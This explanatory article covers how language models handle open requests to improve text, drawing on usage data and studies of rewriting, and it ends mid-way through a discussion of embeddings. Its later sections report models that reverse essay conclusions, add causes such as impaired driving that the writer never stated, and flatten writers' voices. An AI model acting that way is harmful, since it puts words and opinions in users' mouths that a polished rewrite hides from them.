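# What language models take "make this better" to mean when given no criteria

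## What does a request to "make this better" leave the model to decide?

An open improvement request is a request to improve something without specifying in what respect, for whom or for what purpose. For example, people paste an e-mail, an essay or a piece of code into a chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and ask it to make the text or code better. The request contains no standard of quality, so the standard has to come from somewhere else, and much of it comes from the training of the large language model behind the assistant. A default criterion is a property, such as formality or length, that a model pushes towards when the request doesn't specify one.

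An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Ana, a tenant, has drafted a message to her landlord and wants help before she sends it:

> Hi Mr Doyle, sorry to bother you again but the boiler is still not working, it's nine days now and my daughter has a cough. You said someone would come Tuesday and nobody did. I know you're busy. Can you let me know what is happening please. Thanks, Ana

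A shorter, firmer version might read: "The boiler has been off for nine days and nobody came on Tuesday. Please tell me by noon tomorrow when the engineer will arrive." A warmer one might thank Mr Doyle for arranging Tuesday's visit, say that the engineer must have been held up, and mention the cough as something he would surely want to know about. A formal one might begin "Dear Mr Doyle, I am writing further to our previous correspondence regarding the boiler at the above address", then list the dates in order.

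All three versions are defensible, but no single message can be all of them. The warm version depends on sentences the firm version cuts. The cough, at least as Ana describes it, would look odd in the formal version. The firm version also adds a deadline that Ana never set.

Which one is best depends on things that Ana knows but has not typed. One is the reader. Mr Doyle will see the message tonight, but a letting agency or a tribunal may see it in two months, and they would want dates. Another is her purpose. She may want the boiler fixed, or some rent back, or to stay on good terms because the lease is up in March. She also has not said what is wrong with the message. It has a run-on sentence, an apology she may not owe and no clear demand, and a model could work on any of these and leave the rest alone. Finally, she has not said how much the model may change. Some people who ask for an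 improvement want two commas fixed, while others would welcome a complete rewrite.

Some improvements to a text require information that the text doesn't contain. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) describes a user whose assistant had polished an e-mail asking for a training session. The user then asked it to add that the team's regular Monday meeting could host the session. However skilled at editing, the assistant could not have added this on its own, because the fact appeared nowhere earlier in the conversation.

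Real requests range from completely open to quite exact. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) includes an undergraduate's prompt that reads "Make this sentence better", followed by a line about shooting hoops at the local park. Another student wanted a phrase made better with some word other than "lust", which is still vague but rules out one option. A third asked for a text to be "shorter and more concise". *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) cites a more exact request, from a user who wanted paragraphs rewritten at a 9th-grade reading level, in engaging language, with the meaning unchanged. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) records a much more open one, from a user who asked for ideas for phone wallpaper prompts, was evidently unhappy with the answer, and sent the same request again with only the word "Best" added.

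Software engineers call the general problem underspecification. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define it as leaving essential requirements out of a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". They regard it as mainly a problem for developers, whose prompts must work across thousands of cases, whereas an ordinary user needs only one satisfactory reply and can keep asking until it comes. This seems only partly right. Ana can ask again, but only if she notices that the formal version has lost something she wanted, and a fluent rewrite gives her little reason to check.

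### How common such requests are

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best usage data, from an automated classifier run on a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. Writing was one of the three most common topics and the most common at work. Editing or critiquing text the user had supplied was the largest category of writing, at 10.6% of all messages, or more than 250 million a day at the mid-2025 volume of over 2.5 billion. Including translation, about two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to modify the user's own text rather than write something new, according to a United Nations University summary of the findings.

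Writing's share of messages fell from 36% to 24% over that period, according to the same summary, as people found other uses for the product. But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) still listed writing among the leading uses of ChatGPT, which by then had more than 1 billion users.

The rate is higher in office software. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter of them asked for text to be edited. In an earlier sample, the broader category of "content refinement" grew from under 22% of prompts to 28.5% between June and September 2025. The share ranged from 17% in software development to 38% in real estate. Editing also made up a far larger share of Copilot activity than of the official work of the industries Microsoft examined, presumably because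 many people edit at work but few have it in their job description. If so, most of these requests come from people with no training as editors, who may well find it hard to say what they want changed.

Studies from outside the companies show similar use. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who shared their logs in return for free access. Editing or critiquing text the user supplied made up 8.07% of 37,845 Australian conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in each country, and work use included résumés, job applications and letters to clients. Neither sample is nationally representative, and the second consists of people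 who do paid micro-tasks online.

None of these categories separates Ana's request from that of the user who specified a reading level. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, distinguishing users who say exactly what to correct from users who ask for a revision without saying what is wrong. It reports that about 10% of 159,134 WildChat queries asked for some kind of refinement. The researchers then tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems, mostly academic, with and without guidance on what to correct. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over several rounds of revision. When the researchers told models which points they had missed, most of the large ones passed 90% by the fifth round. The hard part for those models was finding out what to fix, even though part of the gap arose because the hints came from the same checklist that the grader used. These were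 also 2025 models answering exam questions rather than editing letters.

### How a chat model comes to have a standard

A chat model starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it is not yet an assistant. Given Ana's message, it might continue with Mr Doyle's reply. But it has already learned from a great deal of text about what good writing is, including style guides, marked essays and threads of advice on complaint letters.

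In the next stage, instruction tuning, developers train the network on requests paired with good responses written by people or other models. Some of those requests ask for improvements, so the model learns somebody's idea of an improvement, whether or not anybody wrote that idea down.

Next come preference data, which record which of two answers a person or a model chose. For example, a rater might see a request to polish a complaint, along with two polished versions, and pick one. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and returns a single number as a score. In reinforcement learning, the chat model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies use different training methods and publish only part of them. Some methods train the chat model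 directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward a correct result instead of a preferred one, but Ana's message has no correct result.

To turn choices into numbers, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts many pairwise choices into a strength score for each competitor. If version A has strength *a* and version B has strength *b*, then

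P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose the formal version of Ana's message has strength 6, the warm one 2 and the firm one 1. The formula predicts that raters will choose formal over warm in 6 out of 8 comparisons, or 75%, and warm over firm in 2 out of 3, or 67%. It also predicts that they will choose formal over firm in 6 out of 7, or 86%, even if no rater has compared those two. A reward model learns these strengths on a logarithmic scale. If it scores two versions *x* and *y*, the predicted chance that raters choose the first is 1 / (1 + e^(*y* − *x*)), so only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

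The formula puts every answer on one line from worse to better, which can hide strong disagreement about what the message is for. If half the raters always choose the warm version and the other half always choose the firm one, each version wins 50% of the time. The two then get equal strength, exactly as they would if no rater cared either way. The raters' reasons are also lost, because only the winning answer is recorded. For complaint letters, the score reflects the choices of those raters, not those of Ana or Mr Doyle.

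A model judge does a similar job. It is a language model prompted to compare or grade outputs in place of a person, and it returns a verdict in words, whereas a reward model returns only a number. Researchers rely heavily on such judges, which seem to work for narrow questions. Yang and colleagues used one to check whether outputs met particular requirements, and its answers matched people's 95.6% of the time on a sample. Kikuta had one decide three times whether a guessed edit request matched the real one, and 98.8% of the individual votes agreed with the majority, which shows consistency rather than accuracy. "Which of these two letters is better?" is a much less specific question, so we can't assume similar agreement there.

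### Two places to look for a default

The changes a model makes to a text can reveal its default criterion. In a rewriting study, researchers ask models to revise existing texts and measure the differences, such as how many words were added or removed, whether contractions disappeared and whether the tone changed. This kind of study is the closest to Ana's situation. If she sent her message to five models and all five removed "sorry to bother you", that would be evidence of a default about apologies (or about this particular apology).

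It can also appear in a model's preferences between versions. Here, to "prefer" a version means only that a model judge picks it more often, or that a reward model scores it higher. Researchers can show the judge two versions of Ana's message that differ almost only in length, swap their order to rule out a bias toward whichever comes first, and count the choices.

A model's revisions may not match its choices between versions. It might write formal prose out of habit, yet pick the plainer of two letters when asked to judge them. A revision changes many things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes the model treats as improvements. A comparison can isolate one feature, but it may require versions that no model would write and no user would send.

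### Better by whose standard?

Suppose a model makes Ana's message more formal. We need a standard to judge whether that is a fault, and there are at least three candidates.

The first standard is what the writer would have done alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students drafted in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after comments from an expert. They gave the first drafts and the same comments to three recent models, whose second drafts differed considerably from the students' own. The students were not working entirely alone, since they had the expert's help. The models had it too, so even the loosest instruction in the study came with some criteria. The standard also has a weakness, because people often ask for help when they cannot improve the text themselves, and a revision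 that matches what they would have done is then not much use to them.

The second standard is what the writer says after seeing the result. Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a small OpenAI model to use as they liked. Those who relied on it heavily were more likely to report that the essay was less creative and not in their own voice. Some had the model write most of the text, so they were judging much more than its editing. Writers' reports can reveal improvements that the first standard misses, since Ana may never have thought of putting the dates in order and be delighted to see it done. The reports can also mislead, because she may approve the formal version only because it matches her idea of a proper letter.

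The third is what readers prefer, which depends heavily on who the readers are. Preference data mostly record the choices of people who compare two answers side by side and have no stake in either. Mr Doyle will see only one message, know who sent it, and have to decide whether to ring the engineer. He might respond fastest to the warm version, while a panel of strangers might pick the formal one. Ana, on her own, would have deleted one "sorry" before sending it.

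## How does the wording change when a model improves a text?

If Ana asked a current model to improve her message, it would probably expand the contraction in "it's nine days now", punctuate the run-on sentence, and replace a few short words with longer ones. Models from three companies make such changes to personal writing, although some change far more than others.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026), a study of 300 first-person stories, averaging 244 words, from Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories, written recollections and similar sources. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. Van Nuenen then compared the rewrites with the originals on 13 features from earlier research on style and authorship.

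The main prompt was "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning." This is close to an open request for improvement, but it does set one criterion, that the meaning stay the same. Nobody rated the rewrites for quality, so the study shows what the models changed, but not whether the stories got better or whether readers would notice most of the changes.

### More formal, more varied, more punctuated

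Van Nuenen gives the size of each change as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual texts typically lie from the average:

*d* = (average after − average before) / standard deviation

Suppose a set of stories averages 8 commas each, with a standard deviation of 4, and the rewritten stories average 12. Then *d* = (12 − 8) / 4 = 1. If the comma counts follow a bell curve, the average rewrite has more commas than 84% of the originals. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative *d* means the feature became rarer.

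These were the main changes under the "improve" prompt, averaged over the three models:

| Feature | Change | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | −31% | −0.48 |
| First-person pronouns | −9% | −0.57 |
| Function words ("the", "of", "but") | −8% | −1.13 |
| Emotion words | +14% | +0.58 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53% | +1.59 |
| Commas | +67% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +326% | +1.12 |
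| Sentence length | +7% | +0.33 |

The percentage change and the value of *d* can look very different for the same feature. Average word length barely varies between stories, so a rise of 8.5% puts a text well outside the normal range. Contractions fell by almost a third, but *d* is only −0.48. This is partly because van Nuenen divided by the standard deviation of the before-and-after differences instead for contractions, pronouns and emotion words. Those three values are closer to zero when the models treat some stories very differently from others, and they aren't strictly comparable with the rest of the column.

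Vocabulary variety is measured as the average number of words a text runs before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below 72%. The percentage increase for dashes is so large partly because dashes were rare at the start, but the change would still be easy to see on the page, since the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

Most of these changes shift the register (the variety of language suited to a situation) from casual speech towards formal prose. In one story, about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying" to "I feel so lost and hurt, and I cannot stop crying." The facts are the same, but the second version sounds calmer. Van Nuenen picked examples with large effects, so the typical rewrite is probably less striking. The rewrites used fewer contractions but more words for feelings, so more formal writing isn't necessarily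 less emotional.

Some changes affect how a narrator tells the story. Clauses about actions and perceptions, such as "I walked" or "I saw" (*d* = −0.31), and causal words such as "because" (−0.47) became rarer. Phrases of hindsight such as "looking back" (+0.49) and abstract nouns such as "realization" (+0.58) became more common. More of the rewritten stories have a narrator who has already drawn a lesson from the events. These effects are smaller than those on vocabulary and commas, but they come closer to changing what the writer said.

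Each of the 13 features moved in the same direction for all three models, but the size of the change varied widely between models. The mean absolute *d* across the features was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a writer who gives two assistants the same story and the same request may get a moderate edit from one and a thorough rewrite from the other.

### "Rewrite" does almost the same as "improve"

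The word "improve" invites a model to apply some idea of good prose, so van Nuenen also tested a second prompt that said only "Please rewrite the following story." The average effect was almost the same, at 1.16 compared with 1.11, and all 13 features again moved in the same direction. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the stories slightly more under this prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly less.

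The word "improve" therefore seems to make little difference. A person who asks only for the same story in different words will still get longer words and fewer contractions. At least for these features, models seem to apply the same default criteria to rewriting in general.

The comparison is flawed because only the "improve" prompt asks the models to preserve the meaning. That request may have limited their changes, and "improve" alone might have produced larger changes than "rewrite". Testing "Please improve the following story" would have settled this, and that prompt is also closer to what people type.

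Other research also suggests that the exact phrasing matters little. Wang and Spitz (2025), in *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, had six models rephrase 819 English paragraphs, most of them from before 2010, with five prompts that ranged from a bare request to rewrite to step-by-step instructions. The three commercial models changed the vocabulary by about the same amount with every prompt. The smaller open models varied more, especially in the length of their versions. None of the five prompts asked for an improvement, so this is better evidence about rewrite requests in general than about "improve".

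### Asking the model to keep the writer's voice

Van Nuenen's third prompt, which asked for an improvement "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone", reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76, but 85% of the changes kept their direction. The exceptions were mainly changes in contractions and sentence length, which reversed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The remaining change was still close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. Vocabulary variety, for example, rose by 35%. The choice of model also mattered more than the instruction. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less when the instruction didn't mention voice (0.60) than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.93) or Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.97) did when the instruction mentioned it.

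The voice instruction reduced the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. Most of the figures fit this explanation, but contractions are an exception, because models normally remove them and the instruction brought the average effect on them to about zero. The instruction may instead work best on features that people commonly associate with voice. Many people would mention contractions if asked what makes a text sound like its author, but few would mention the share of function words.

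With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instruction could also backfire. In one story, the narrator worries about a stranger in an online chat who has changed their name to something self-hating, and sends them a message. Under the voice prompt, the model added "Something inside me shifted" and a happiness that "settles over you softly". The original contains nothing like this. Across all 300 stories, Claude's versions also resembled one another more under the voice prompt than under the plain "improve" prompt. The other two models showed little or no such effect. Perhaps "voice" and "emotional tone" led the model to write in the usual style of expressive personal essays, but the study cannot test this.

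### Shorter or longer?

Length doesn't have one consistent direction. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, asked models to improve argumentative texts and found that long essays generally became shorter, while very short arguments became longer. The figures below, in characters, are for a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the strongest model they tested:

| Texts | Original | Improved | Change |
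|---|---|---|---|
| Very short arguments | 472 | 662 | +40% |
| Student essays, various topics | 1,920 | 1,830 | −5% |
| Essays on self-driving cars, first draft | 3,128 | 2,348 | −25% |
| The same essays, second draft | 3,464 | 2,512 | −27% |
| The same essays, third draft | 4,075 | 2,551 | −37% |

Longer originals mostly remained the longer texts after improvement, with a correlation of about 0.84 between original and improved length across four models. The improved texts ranged from 662 to 2,551 characters, so the models were clearly not bringing every text to a single length, though they may still move texts part of the way towards a typical one.

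The improved texts varied less in length than the originals. The longest group of originals was almost nine times as long as the shortest, but for the improved texts the ratio was less than four. The essays on self-driving cars, which Abdulhai and colleagues also used, are the best test because the same 86 students wrote all three drafts on the same topic. The students' third drafts were on average 946 characters longer than their first drafts, but the improved versions of those two drafts differed by only 203, so the model's edits removed most of the difference in length that the students' revisions had made.

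So there may be a typical length for a given kind of text. Interpolating between the first two rows of the table gives a rough estimate of 1,600 characters, or 270 words, for the length at which this model would neither add nor cut. But those two groups differ in genre as well as length, and the estimate fits other data badly. Wang and Spitz's paragraphs were about ten sentences long, probably somewhat below 270 words, so the models should have lengthened them slightly. Instead, all six models shortened them, by almost 25% in the most extreme case. Perhaps a model is less inclined to add material when asked to "rephrase" a text than when asked to "improve" it.

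CLEAR's prompt also gave more guidance than Ana would. It didn't specify how to improve the argument, but it included examples of sentences that students had revised, and a model could infer from those how much to add or cut. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

Some newer models may behave differently. According to van Nuenen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added about nine sentences to the average story, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro removed four or five by merging them. All three also made sentences longer on average. If both findings are right, Claude's versions must have been much longer than the originals. Claude's longer sentences are a little odd, since van Nuenen attributes the extra ones to splitting, which would normally make sentences shorter.

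Word length changed more predictably. Llama 3.1 raised it by 18% to 26% in every group of texts, whether the text grew or shrank, and scores on a standard measure of reading ease fell by more than 40%. But the smaller models in CLEAR made the texts easier to read. Ana's message of about 50 words would most likely become longer and use longer words.

### What a human editor does with the same text

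Any editor changes the wording, so these figures need a human comparison. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* (Sung, Csuros and Sung, 2025) provides one, using 656 English essays by college students from ten Asian countries and regions. Five professional proofreaders had already corrected the essays. The researchers gave the uncorrected versions to GPT-4o and two small open models and told them to correct errors and inappropriate wording until the essays were fully intelligible.

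Human proofreaders and models both made neighbouring words go together more naturally. The proofreaders barely changed the range of vocabulary, adding an average of 0.6 distinct words per essay, while the models added 17 to 20. The models also used rarer and more abstract words. Adjectives attached to nouns increased by 127 to 205 per 10,000 words, compared with a statistically insignificant 18 for the proofreaders. For example, "the social problem" became "a significant social problem", although the student had said nothing about significance. In another essay, "I often can smell" became "I often catch a whiff". The original needed at most a change of word order, and the new phrase means something slightly different.

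GPT-4o and the proofreaders also turned more verbs and adjectives into nouns, a common way of making prose sound formal. GPT-4o added about 150 such nouns per 10,000 words and the proofreaders about 60. So professional editors also make prose more formal, at least in student essays, but much less than GPT-4o does.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the proofreaders were also told not to rewrite the essays, add content or change the organization, and the models' prompt left this out. Some of the gap may come from that restriction. The proofreaders also differed in how they interpreted the job. When all five corrected the same eight essays, the average number of words they edited ranged from 40 to 60.

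The models replaced a lot of acceptable wording even though their task was much narrower than an open improvement request. Length was the one thing they mostly left alone. GPT-4o added about six words per essay and Llama 3.1 cut about three, while the DeepSeek model cut 15.

Abdulhai and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models' revisions of student essays with the students' own. They measured how far each essay's mix of words moved from the first draft, on a scale where 0 means no change. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the models' averaged 0.476, with more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns.

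Some commercial writing tools keep more of the original wording than language models do. Wang and Spitz also ran their paragraphs through four such tools and accepted every suggestion. They measured overlap as the number of distinct words found in both the original and the new version, divided by the number found in either. Grammarly's versions scored 0.90 and Wordtune's 0.71, while all six language models scored below 0.6.

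### Do the texts become more alike?

Normalization means that differently written texts move towards one common style. The differences between the texts have to shrink, so a change in the average isn't enough to show it. If every story gained exactly five commas, the average would rise, but the stories would differ in their number of commas as much as before.

The differences between texts also shrink in van Nuenen's study, but less than the averages move. On a larger set of 58 stylistic features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 78% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro of 74% and GPT-5.4 of 60%. If editing had no overall effect on variety, we would expect about 50%, so GPT-5.4's result is modest. Claude's rewrites were on average 9% closer to the centre of their group than the originals were to theirs.

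Van Nuenen also tested whether rewrites could be matched to their originals by style. The test compared each rewrite with all 300 originals and picked the most similar, using only word length and patterns of letters, the kind of stylistic traces that researchers use to identify an author. It found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but for only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. Any reader could still match most of the stories by their plots.

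This is weaker evidence of normalization than the variance figures. Matching rewrites to their originals can fail because the texts have converged, but it can also fail because they have all moved the same distance in the same direction, so that each rewrite is closest to another writer's original. The test also lacks a human baseline, and a heavy-handed copy-editor might leave many stories just as hard to match.

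Van Nuenen also suggests that texts approach the common style from both sides, because contractions fell in the oral histories but rose slightly in the more formal recollections. The evidence is shaky. In the main text, contractions fall in Reddit posts, but in a supplementary table for GPT-5.4 alone they rise, even though these posts had the most contractions to begin with. Each of the other 12 features moved in the same direction in all three kinds of source. A simpler explanation is that all the texts move towards formal prose and the informal ones have further to go.

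Each rewritten story used a wider range of words than the original, but many texts can each become more varied by drawing on the same new words. A reader would notice this repetition only across many texts. In Wang and Spitz's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 16% more distinct words than the originals when it rephrased speeches, 14% more for literature and 13% more for interview transcripts. Over the whole collection, the increase was only 4.5%, which suggests that many of the added words were the same each time. The three open models reduced the total vocabulary by 18–29%, no doubt partly because they shortened the texts so much.

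Older models narrowed the range of styles too. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. One of the 12 prompts asked the model to polish a text and improve its overall quality, which is nearly Ana's request. But the main results come from two other prompts, one to rephrase the text and one to use the best grammar and make any other necessary revisions.

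The researchers combined five measures, mostly of vocabulary, into a complexity score for each text. The variance of this score fell in 11 of the 12 main comparisons, usually by a fifth to a third, and by half when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. It rose by about a quarter when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts.

The same team tested whether rewriting hides clues about the writer. They trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to guess personal traits from original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions and scored the guesses with F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The score for guessing the age group of members of the US Congress fell from 0.351 to 0.260, hardly better than the 0.244 of random guessing. The score for gender fell from 0.694 to 0.623, still well above chance. After rewriting, the classifiers more often mislabelled the writers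 as older, male, Democratic and low in empathy.

These guesses come from classifiers, and human readers may pick up on other clues. The classifiers were also not trained on rewritten text, so part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar style rather than lost information. The team checked particular clues directly, with mixed results. The link between gender and words for negative emotions mostly disappeared. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns was no longer statistically significant, but it only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. Neurotic writers' texts still had more negative words after the rewrite, by about the same margin.

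Models also remove clues to the writer's mood and intentions, which may matter more to a reader than age or gender. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) points out that models remove shouting, swearing, repeated punctuation and intensifiers, which people use to show how strongly they feel. After a model has rewritten two messages, a moderator may no longer be able to tell which writer was hostile.

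## Does the improved text still say what the writer meant?

Ana's message contains the sentence "You said someone would come Tuesday and nobody did." A model could put a comma after "Tuesday" without changing what she is telling Mr Doyle. If it wrote "I understand that Tuesday's visit may have been delayed," the message would be more polite but would lose the complaint that he broke a promise. Counts of commas and contractions can't show which of these edits changes her meaning.

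Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison of models' and students' revisions of 86 essays on self-driving cars is a more direct test of whether a writer's meaning survives. The models were GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. (The paper gives the Haiku version as 3.5 in some places and 4.5 in another.) All three are small, cheap models, and the companies' best models might have edited more carefully. Each prompt began "You are given an essay draft." and continued in one of five ways:

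| Type of edit | Rest of the prompt |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | "The text is only the first paragraph. Finish the rest of the essay." |
| Expansion | "Expand on the ideas in the following draft with more detail and depth." |

The full general prompt was "You are given an essay draft. Revise the essay." The team ran each prompt with and without the comments an expert had written for the student. Without the comments, the general prompt contains no criteria, so it is close to an open improvement request, although "revise" may lead to bigger changes of content than "improve" does.

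### Where the essays moved

To compare meanings, the team used an embedding model, a program that turns texts into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts about similar things. They reduced each list to two numbers, plotted every essay as a point and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. All three models produced longer arrows that pointed the same way. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude moved them least. For general revisions, the expert's comments limited the movement but didn't prevent it.

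Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the common direction as a move towards one opinion, support for self-driving cars. The map alone can't confirm this, because formal vocabulary also affects an embedding. All three models made the essays more formal, so the arrows would probably line up to some extent even if every essay had kept its student's opinion.

The models replaced a lot of words. Claude changed the least of the three, with an average word-change score of 0.476. GPT-5 mini's score was nearly three times the students', and many of its versions scored above 0.7. With the general prompt, pronouns fell by 40–60% and adjectives rose by 57–90%, whereas the students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%. According to a model judge that sorted the arguments, the models' versions also relied less on personal experience and more on statistics and logic.

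### An essay that changed its conclusion

One student's first draft opened with the night of a roommate's twenty-first birthday, when a group of friends swerved into a tree on a windy, slippery road. The student then weighed reasons for and against self-driving cars and ended up "wary" of them and unwilling to buy one, partly because driving is calming and enjoyable. In the second draft, the student took a harder line, arguing that society should not popularize these cars because they would make travellers less mindful, eliminate transport jobs and be vulnerable to the weather.

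By contrast, GPT-5 mini's general revision has the narrator recommend cautious, phased adoption and then, in the conclusion, support "the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology". The narrator still refuses to buy a self-driving car, but only for now, and the revision omits the pleasure of driving.

The model also added a cause for the accident. The student had mentioned tiredness, distraction and alcohol only as things that affect drivers in general. In the model's version, "impaired driving judgment" helped cause this crash, which comes close to accusing an injured friend of drunk driving.

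The student's first draft never said what society should do, so whether the model reversed its conclusion depends on how we read that draft. If the expert had asked for a clearer position, the student and the model both gave one, but their positions were opposite. The model had no access to the student's opinion and had to guess it, which it did incorrectly.

Not every rewrite reversed the writer's position. Another student called self-driving cars more of a hindrance than a help, and all five of GPT-5 mini's versions remained broadly against them, though the grammar version limited the verdict to "the near term". Abdulhai and colleagues write that models "frequently" changed the conclusion, but support this with selected examples rather than a count, so we don't know how many of the 86 essays were affected.

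### Do light edits protect the meaning?

Abdulhai and colleagues also report changes of meaning under the minimal and grammar prompts. The "minimal" prompt asks for a rewrite of about the same length, so changes of meaning there are less alarming than they would be after a request for a light edit, which more or less rules out changes of content. The models did rewrite the essays. With the expert's comments, their average scores for word change were between 0.57 and 0.62, all higher than Claude's 0.476 under the general prompt. Adjectives still rose by 40–87% and pronouns fell by 31–56%.

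The grammar prompt, however, moved the essays much less than the minimal prompt did. Next to each map the team prints a "shift", apparently the average distance that the essays moved. With one embedding model, the shift under the grammar prompt was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini. Under the minimal prompt, the same two models had shifts of 0.24 to 0.35.

The expert's comments may account for part of even these small shifts. Measured with a second embedding model, the grammar shift was only about 0.01 for each of the three models without the comments, but 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini with them. The comments were presumably about the argument, since that is what the students revised, so a model given both the comments and a request to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions.

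A third essay, in favour of self-driving cars, shows how hard the results are to interpret. GPT-5 mini's grammar version added worries about hacking, legal liability and lost jobs, none of which the student had raised. The student's own second draft also gained a passage on opposition to the cars, probably because the expert had asked for one, so it is unclear whether the model's additions were a serious overreach.

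Another change in the same essay is harder to excuse, because no rule of grammar requires it. The student predicted that car insurance might eventually fade away, then went further in the second draft and called it irrelevant. In the grammar version, insurance premiums and policies merely change.

Asking a model to fix the grammar seems to preserve the meaning much better than an open-ended request does, but doesn't guarantee it. If Ana wants to fix mistakes, she would be safer asking the model to correct them than asking it to make her message better.

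### Neutral essays about money

Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write about money and happiness. Fifty-five of them had access to a model, and the researchers separated those who relied on it heavily from those who only asked it for information or advice.

The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access to a model. This is a relative increase, so if 40% of the essays written without a model had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would have been about 68%.

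The published test statistics imply about 26 heavy users. They also imply that these users rated their essays lower than people without access rated theirs, with a Cohen's *d* of roughly 1.4 for voice and 0.5 for creativity. So the loss of voice was very large, but the evidence for a loss of creativity is much weaker.

Yet the heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written without a model. They also reported about as much struggle, so they weren't obviously giving up their voice for an easier time. Abdulhai and colleagues call this a paradox. Perhaps few people mind losing their voice in an essay they write for strangers for $8. The study also had only 26 heavy users, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in satisfaction.

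The result on neutrality has a more serious problem: access to the model was random, but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more inclined to let a model write the essay, and would probably have written a neutral one anyway. The light users' essays resembled those of people without access, which could mean that light use does no harm, or that people with firm opinions used the model lightly. Comparing all 55 people who had access against all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

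GPT-4o labeled which essays were neutral, but a writer may have wanted a neutral essay. One participant told the assistant to argue that people need money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The paper's appendix describes the result as "a neutral balanced take", but the text closely follows the participant's thesis. Another participant asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one, and then a third that did justice to both.

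Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the generated essays fail to convey people's actual opinions. Showing this would have required knowing those opinions beforehand, but their opening questionnaire covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, not views on money. Heavy users did submit more neutral essays. It is less clear that the model led anyone to abandon a view, or that it would have the same effect when editing a finished draft.

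### Why opposite conclusions can look similar

Van Nuenen found high embedding similarity between originals and rewrites, as did Sourati and colleagues. Researchers often take such similarity as a sign that the meaning was preserved. Abdulhai and colleagues also used embeddings but concluded that the meaning had changed. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an embedding mainly captures what a text is about and how it is worded.

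The usual score is cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, it is

similarity = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *b*)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

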